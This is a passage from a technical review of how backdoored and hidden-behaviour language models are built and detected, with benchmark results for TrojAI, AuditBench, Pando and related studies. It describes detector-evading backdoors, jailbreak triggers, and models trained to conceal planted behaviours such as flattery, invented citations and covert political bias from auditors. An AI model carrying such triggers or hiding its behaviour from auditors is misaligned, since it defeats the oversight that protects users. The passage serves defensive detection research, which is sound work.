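A sample of this size is therefore enough to test whether detectors usually do worse on one architecture than another, but not to rule out that they fail on a particular combination of architecture, trigger, number of classes and training recipe. An attacker needs only one such combination, so a detector's worst-case performance may matter more than its average over all models.

The collection also sampled the possible models unevenly. Reese and colleagues recommend that future rounds vary fewer settings, which would make it easier to identify why a detector fails.

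### Why a shared starting point helps

Comparing weights between models is hard because the units in a hidden layer have no natural order. If two units swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes the same function. A layer of ten units therefore has 10! (3,628,800) equivalent arrangements.

Two networks trained from different random weights may therefore detect the same feature with different units. The weight in position 500 might help recognise red edges in one network and background trees in another. Across many such networks, the values in position 500 give a classifier mostly noise.

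Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network, largely avoids this problem. Networks fine-tuned from one public model tend to keep its arrangement, so position 500 has much the same role in all of them. A shared starting point also lets the detector subtract the public model's weights.

Subtraction alone doesn't change whether a linear rule can separate clean from backdoored models, because it shifts them all by the same amount. It helps when combined with the next step in Huster and colleagues' method, which divides each layer's numbers by their standard deviation. Subtracting first makes that standard deviation reflect the small changes made in fine-tuning, rather than mostly the large weights inherited from the public model. In the August 2023 question-answering round, subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97.

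For networks trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues sorted the weights within each layer from smallest to largest, so that position 500 always holds the 500th smallest weight, however the units are arranged. Sorting discards each weight's original position, so it can make results worse when the networks share a starting point.

| Collection | Network and dataset | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
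|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, September 2022 | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, September 2022 | ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
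| TrojAI, September 2022 | Transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Huster and colleagues report that the TrojAI networks in the table were fine-tuned from public models, while those in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition, were trained from random weights. The unsorted method would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on TrojAI.

### A thousand weights and a straight line

Huster and colleagues' classifier is simple. It ranks a network's layers by how well each separates the labelled clean models from the backdoored ones, and keeps the best 25. From these it keeps the 1,000 individual weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5. It then combines them in a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a backdoor as

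1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b))

where the x values are the model's weights after subtraction and scaling, and the classifier learns the w values and b from the labelled models.

Choosing 1,000 weights out of millions risks picking up noise. The September 2022 round had 288 training models in three architectures, or about 96 for each. With 48 clean and 48 backdoored models, the AUC of an uninformative weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Out of 25 million uninformative weights, roughly 600 would have an AUC above 0.75 or below 0.25 by chance. A classifier built on these would do well on its training models but fail on new ones. Huster and colleagues' classifier scored 0.99 on the hidden test models, so it had found real differences between the clean and backdoored models in that round.

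The method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. The January 2022 text round provided only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the researchers added the test models to the training set and tested on the holdout models, the average AUC was 0.77. Someone who has downloaded a single model would usually have to train dozens of similar ones first and guess what kind of backdoor to put in half of them.

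### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge was meant to test whether detectors could find backdoors designed to be hard to detect. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes 3,000 networks for the main detection task, half of them backdoored, covering four image datasets. The task attracted at most 18 teams, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026).

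The three existing detectors that the organisers tried had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74, with Neural Cleanse the best. The winning team reached 0.9998.

In another of the competition's tasks, attackers had to make backdoored MNIST networks that existing detectors would miss. The best entry reduced the strongest detector's score to 0.49, no better than guessing. The organisers then used another of the top three entries to build 500 backdoored networks, mixed them with 500 clean ones and invited teams to identify the backdoored ones. Existing detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, but two teams reached 1.00.

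A backdoor that escapes known detectors can therefore still be easy for a new one to find. But all 1,000 networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same dataset, and a single method produced all the backdoors, so perfect detection is weak evidence of how well the detectors would do on an unfamiliar attack.

### Backdoors, or traces of how they were made?

To make the backdoors hard to detect, Mazeika and colleagues trained the backdoored networks starting from the weights of clean networks rather than from scratch. The clean and backdoored networks in the competition therefore differed in their training history as well as in whether they had a backdoor.

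A detector could rely on that difference. If the extra training slightly shrank the weights, for example, a classifier could learn to recognise shrunken weights and reach a high AUC without finding anything related to a trigger. It would then wrongly flag any clean network whose owner had trained it a little longer. The CIFAR-100 result in the table above fits this explanation. Without sorting, the classifier should have done poorly on networks whose units were in different orders, yet its AUC was 1.00. A change that pushed most of a layer's weights in the same direction would be detectable whatever the order of the units.

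The organisers could have tested for this by giving some of the clean networks the same extra training without a trigger. A detector that flagged these would be responding to the training history.

Another task gave evidence that networks also contain readable signs of the backdoor itself. Every network in the task had a backdoor, and teams had to predict which class the backdoor produced. The winners were right 98.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the best existing method. Differences between clean and backdoored networks can't explain this, because the task included no clean networks. Recovering the trigger's position and shape was much harder. The best team's predicted areas overlapped the true ones by only 28.4% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area).

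Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks of their own from scratch on Fashion-MNIST. They trained the classifier on networks with one trigger, a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on networks with the other. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so the classifier had not just memorised one trigger. It could still have been detecting a side effect of training on mislabelled images, since both sets of backdoored networks were trained that way. Such a classifier would be useful to a buyer worried about poisoned training data, but it would miss a backdoor added in another way.

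The February 2023 TrojAI round is the strongest evidence that such classifiers can depend on the details of a collection. Seven versions of the method scored between 0.51 and 0.56 on test models with different triggers and a different mix of data. The main version had a cross-entropy of 1.14, much worse than the 0.69 from predicting 0.5 every time, because it often assigned high probability to the wrong answer.

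Nobody has fully explained why weight analysis works when it does. Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored networks have larger weights, which they might need to react strongly to a small trigger. They compared each layer's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) in clean and backdoored ResNets from September 2022. The norms overlapped so much that their average size was useless for telling the two groups apart, but a classifier given the norms of all the layers separately was right 64% of the time. The researchers say they have no strong justification for why the norms should reveal a backdoor.

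### Backdoors that seldom work

TrojAI's evaluators had rejected models whose triggers were unreliable. They later used some of these models to test whether detectors developed on strong backdoors could also find weak ones.

In the August 2023 question-answering round, a backdoored model had to score at least 0.75 on inputs with the trigger to be accepted, where 1 meant it always gave the attacker's answer. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. On ordinary questions, they scored about the same as the accepted models.

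The evaluators ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors found the weak backdoors almost as easily as the strong ones. Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not overfitted to strong backdoors.

A detector that does nearly as well when the trigger usually fails may be picking up a trace of the poisoned training data instead of the behaviour the data was meant to produce. Weight analysis, which was among the best approaches in that round, never tests how the model behaves.

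The result was different for large language models. In the April 2024 round, every trigger in an accepted model had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators collected 12 rejected models whose triggers all fell short of that and tested the best detector from each team on them. Four detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on the original test models, but their results on the rejected models varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

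At least two teams with perfect scores in the original round had searched for the trigger or the text it produced. Such methods depend on the backdoor's behaviour, so they would plausibly work less well when it is unreliable. But 12 models are too few for a precise comparison. If the evaluators compared them with six clean models, a detector that guessed at random would have an AUC between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 95% of such tests.

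## Language models with planted behaviours

TrojAI's rounds had fewer models as the models got larger. The second image round had 1,392 models of about 0.16 GB each, while the April 2024 round of large language models had 24 of about 12.7 GB each. Training a language model of that size from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every model in a collection, so researchers fine-tune copies of a few public models.

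Many language models with planted behaviours use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, the fine-tuned layer uses W + BA instead, where B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. With r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for this layer, compared with 16.8 million in W.

A collection can still be large if its base model is small. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to make 720 models from one model with 2 billion weights. But all 720 share the same starting weights, so they provide only one case for any question about the base model.

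### Twelve test models

The April 2024 round had 12 models for developing detectors and 12 for testing them. If half of the test models had backdoors, there were 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model. AUC is the share of these pairs that a detector ranks correctly, with a tie counting as half, so each pair was worth 1/36, or about 0.03. Two teams whose scores differed by 0.06 could have differed on only two pairs.

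Luck can also produce a respectable score. A detector that guessed at random would reach an AUC of at least 0.75 about 9% of the time, and the best of 20 such detectors would reach it about 85% of the time. A perfect score is much less likely by luck, because only one of the 924 ways of dividing the ranking between clean and backdoored models gives an AUC of 1.00. The four perfect scores in this round were therefore almost certainly not luck. They are still weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on other models, since a detector that catches all six backdoored models could miss up to 39% of similar ones.

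TrojAI's October 2024 round had 136 test models, which made its scores much finer-grained, but only 11 labelled models to learn from. Weight analysis generally needs far more, so a team that wanted to use it would have had to train more models itself.

### Linear probes on 40 models

TrojAI's evaluators trained 209 models while preparing the April 2024 round. They used the first 40, whether or not each was good enough for the round, to study how a language model represents a backdoor internally. In each of the 40, a fixed trigger phrase made the model produce another fixed phrase.

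As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. The evaluators collected the activations of the last token for many texts, half of which contained the trigger. They counted the backdoor as active if the text contained the trigger and the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens. A linear probe is a simple classifier for telling the two groups apart. Its direction w is the difference between their average activations, and its score for a new text with activations h is the dot product of the two:

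w = (average h when active) − (average h when inactive)

score = w · h

Suppose each text has only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) when the backdoor is active and (1, 2) when it is not. Then w is (2, −1). A text with activations (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, and one with (1, 1.5) scores 0.5. The midpoint of the two averages scores 2.5, so a probe with that threshold would classify the first text as active and the second as inactive.

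A probe could also do well by recognising the last word of the trigger. To prevent this, the evaluators made a second version of the test in which the clean texts ended with that word too. Probes on the model's input, before the first layer, did quite well in the original version but no better than guessing in the second. Probes after about four layers did well in both.

For each backdoor, the evaluators trained a probe at every layer and recorded the best AUC. The average was 0.935, but this combined two very different groups.

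| Where the planted response appeared in training | Average best AUC | Standard deviation | Correlation between AUC and attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.48 |
| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 | −0.20 |

The correlation between AUC and attack success rate was 0.82 across all the backdoors, but it was much weaker within the groups and negative in one of them. The position of the response affected both how often the trigger worked and how well the probe did, so the overall correlation does not by itself show that reliable backdoors are easier to read.

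The difference between the groups may be partly due to how the test worked. The last token's activations contain the model's prediction for the next token, so if the planted response comes next, the probe only has to detect that prediction. If the response can come later, the next token may be an ordinary word, and a response that starts more than 50 tokens later counts as inactive.

These probes also can't tell a buyer whether a model has a backdoor, because training one requires texts that contain the trigger.

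### Backdoors planted with typical settings

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) examines whether detectors' performance depends on the training recipe used to plant the backdoor. The researchers first ran three detectors on 140 review classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models judged correctly |
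|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Weight-analysis classifier | 100% | 69% |

PICCOLO and DBS both use trigger inversion. The weight-analysis classifier learned from 100 models that the team trained with typical TrojAI settings.

The team then planted its own backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model. It used two datasets (film reviews and hate speech) and three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure). It trained the models on the poisoned data at three intensities (unusually light, standard and unusually heavy). Testing three detectors on each combination of dataset and trigger gave 18 comparisons. Heavy training and light training each made backdoors harder to detect than standard training did in 12 of the 18.

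Benchmark builders tend to choose settings that plant a strong backdoor quickly, so their models cover only part of the range of intensities. Detection was very uneven even for standard backdoors. PICCOLO caught almost none of them in the film-review models, although it had caught 81% in TrojAI's review classifiers. Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on models from the whole range. They measured only the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, so some failures may come from a badly placed threshold rather than from ranking backdoored models poorly against clean ones.

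### What a model does without the trigger

For *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 experiments with eight attacks on six language models, including several versions of Llama. One of the attackers' goals was jailbreaking, or getting a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. The table shows how often this worked, with the figures for backdoored models averaged over five attacks.

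| Model | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 10.5% | 10.3% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.5% | 57.6% | 88.9% |

The original Mistral already answered most of the harmful requests, so the two models' similar results in the last column don't mean that the backdoor had a similar effect on both. An attack success rate alone doesn't separate the backdoor's effect from the model's earlier behaviour.

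A newer benchmark, *ToxScreen* (2026), contains six language models with backdoors, along with matched clean models. It reports a similar problem with searching for triggers. Trying every word in a model's vocabulary turned up many that made the model misbehave, but most were general-purpose jailbreaks rather than the planted trigger. The matched clean models help to tell the two apart.

The choice of base model could also change how strong an attack appears. One attack in BackdoorLLM uses a topic as its trigger and tries to make the model write about it with a particular sentiment. It succeeded 13.8% of the time on Llama 2 7B, 39.0% on Llama 3 8B, 72.7% on Mistral 7B and 81.7% on Llama 2 13B. An experiment on Llama 2 7B alone would have suggested that the attack hardly works. However, Li and colleagues give no measure of spread, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

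They also tested defences on Llama 2 7B. The best, CleanGen, cut the success rate from 84.1% to 0.1% for backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests. Jailbreaking was harder to prevent. The published comparison gives an average undefended jailbreaking rate of 96.1%, but this seems to be an error, because the five rates behind it are identical to those for a different task elsewhere in the paper. The main results give an average of 84.2%. Five of the six defences left the rate between 83.0% and 85.7%, so they probably had almost no effect. CleanGen reduced it to 42.2%, not far above the rate without the trigger, which was about a third.

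### AuditBench

Some newer collections contain models with planted behaviours that need no secret trigger phrase. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to compare tools for auditing, the search for unwanted behaviour in a model. The 14 planted behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

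The team planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods. The combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An auditing agent, itself a language model, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Without the helper, the three tools of this kind did no better than chat.

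Tools that inspect a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against admissions, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on those with the stronger training. A collection containing only the first group would have made these tools look useful. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest of the four groups of models to 22.2% on the hardest.

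The ranking of tools also depended on which behaviours were planted. In one setup, the agent read summaries from Petri, an existing program that probes models in long conversations. With these summaries, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Petri lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%, but a different mix of behaviours could have reversed that result.

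Each tool's score comes from 896 runs, but these cover only 14 behaviours. If success varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average would have a standard error of about 30/√14, or 8 points. Comparing tools on the same behaviours removes some of this uncertainty.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models. One of the results they highlight comes from one of those 12, where an inspection tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16.

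The labels in such a collection need checking. The team reports that all 56 models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did. It also released smaller versions based on Qwen3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 of these. Only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. If an auditor found nothing in one of the other six, the benchmark would count that as a failure, although there may have been little to find.

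### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main reason to plant behaviours in a language model is that the tester then knows what a tool should find. Nobody has a full list of the unwanted habits that a model picked up in ordinary training, so when a tool finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether it missed something or there was nothing to find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses three families of models with planted secrets for this reason. In one family, each model is trained not to reveal a secret word.

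Pando, the collection of 720 models, defines its planted behaviours even more exactly. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a rule that depends on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An auditing program saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any inspection tool. When they were false or missing, the best kind of inspection tool improved accuracy by only three to five percentage points, and several others gave no reliable benefit.

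The opposing argument is that planting a behaviour leaves marks that ordinary training does not. The main evidence comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts, and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

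δⱼ = average of (h fine-tuned − h original) at token j

They then converted these differences into words. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and the words obtained from its differences included "cat" and "kitty". They also added the differences to the model's activations while it generated text, which made the text resemble the fine-tuning data.

An auditing agent given this information and allowed five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the information, an agent allowed 50 prompts did so for 39%. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

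Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its error by always making words about baking slightly more likely. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of δ with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them.

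TrojAI's evaluators noticed something similar in the April 2024 round. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model trained on it would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". Training had made the trigger itself an unusually likely output, which made the planted behaviour easier to detect. In the October round, the evaluators planted less rigid behaviour, such as answering a question properly and then moving on to advertise an invented product.

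This evidence is convincing about the traces, but it doesn't show how much harder a natural behaviour would be to find, because the chat-tuned models had no particular hidden behaviour for the agent to identify. Measuring the difference would require natural behaviours with known answers, which researchers lack.

The objection also matters less for backdoors than for habits that arise by accident, because an attacker may well fine-tune a public model just as the researchers do. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum urge caution about extending results from narrow fine-tuning to other kinds of training, but they point out that some companies let customers do narrow fine-tuning, where results on planted models apply directly.

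Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-tested 80 of the Pando models and found that fine-tuning had damaged them. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and some could no longer give any reason for a decision. The team planted the same rules again with a gentler method. The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to be those on which one inspection tool, the logit lens, improved most. (The logit lens converts a model's activations partway through its layers into likely next words.)

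This weakens an argument that Zhong and colleagues make for Pando. They accept that its models are unrealistic, but argue that tools which struggle in such a simple setting will probably also struggle with real models. That follows only if the planted rules are easier to find than real behaviour. If the damage hid some of the rules, a tool could fail on Pando and still work on an undamaged model.

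### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data so that the model can't treat every text as if it were about baking. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary text for every ten about the planted subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well, especially the smallest Llama.

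A weaker behaviour may be harder to detect for that reason alone. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by adjusting training until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. Each of their 61 models is one of two small base models, trained by one of seven methods to show one of three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food.

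One test of mixing used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour much harder to identify in two, made it much easier in two and made little difference in four. With the logit lens, mixing had a moderate tendency to make behaviours harder to read. The earlier result may therefore depend on the tool, the strength of the behaviour or both.

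No planting method consistently made behaviours the easiest or hardest to detect, and the ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference by comparison, although Szablewski and colleagues checked this for only one behaviour. They recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways, with the strength of the behaviour matched across those models.

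They also tried two less common methods. In the first, they built the behaviour into the data for a regular stage of the base model's training, and the behaviour was usually among the hardest to identify in the resulting models. In the second, they trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of tests on these models, compared with 41.1% on the models trained directly. The first method seems realistic because it resembles how a model might pick up a habit from its normal training data. The case for the second is weaker, since a behaviour can be hard to identify without resembling a natural one.

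Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without checking its effects. Among 19 of the Lottery models, some of those trained on a mixture with chat data had lost chat quality. They propose moving the fine-tuned model partway back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) · W original + q · W fine-tuned

With q = 0.7, every weight keeps 70% of the change from fine-tuning. A smaller q preserves more of the model's general abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so the tester has to choose a value that keeps enough of both.

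Researchers can also look for models that already withhold known information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses language models from China that censor certain topics. A tester can check the models' answers against the facts, and no researcher had to plant the behaviour. But this works only for censored topics, and if the developers taught the censorship with a narrow set of examples, that training may also have left traces in the models.
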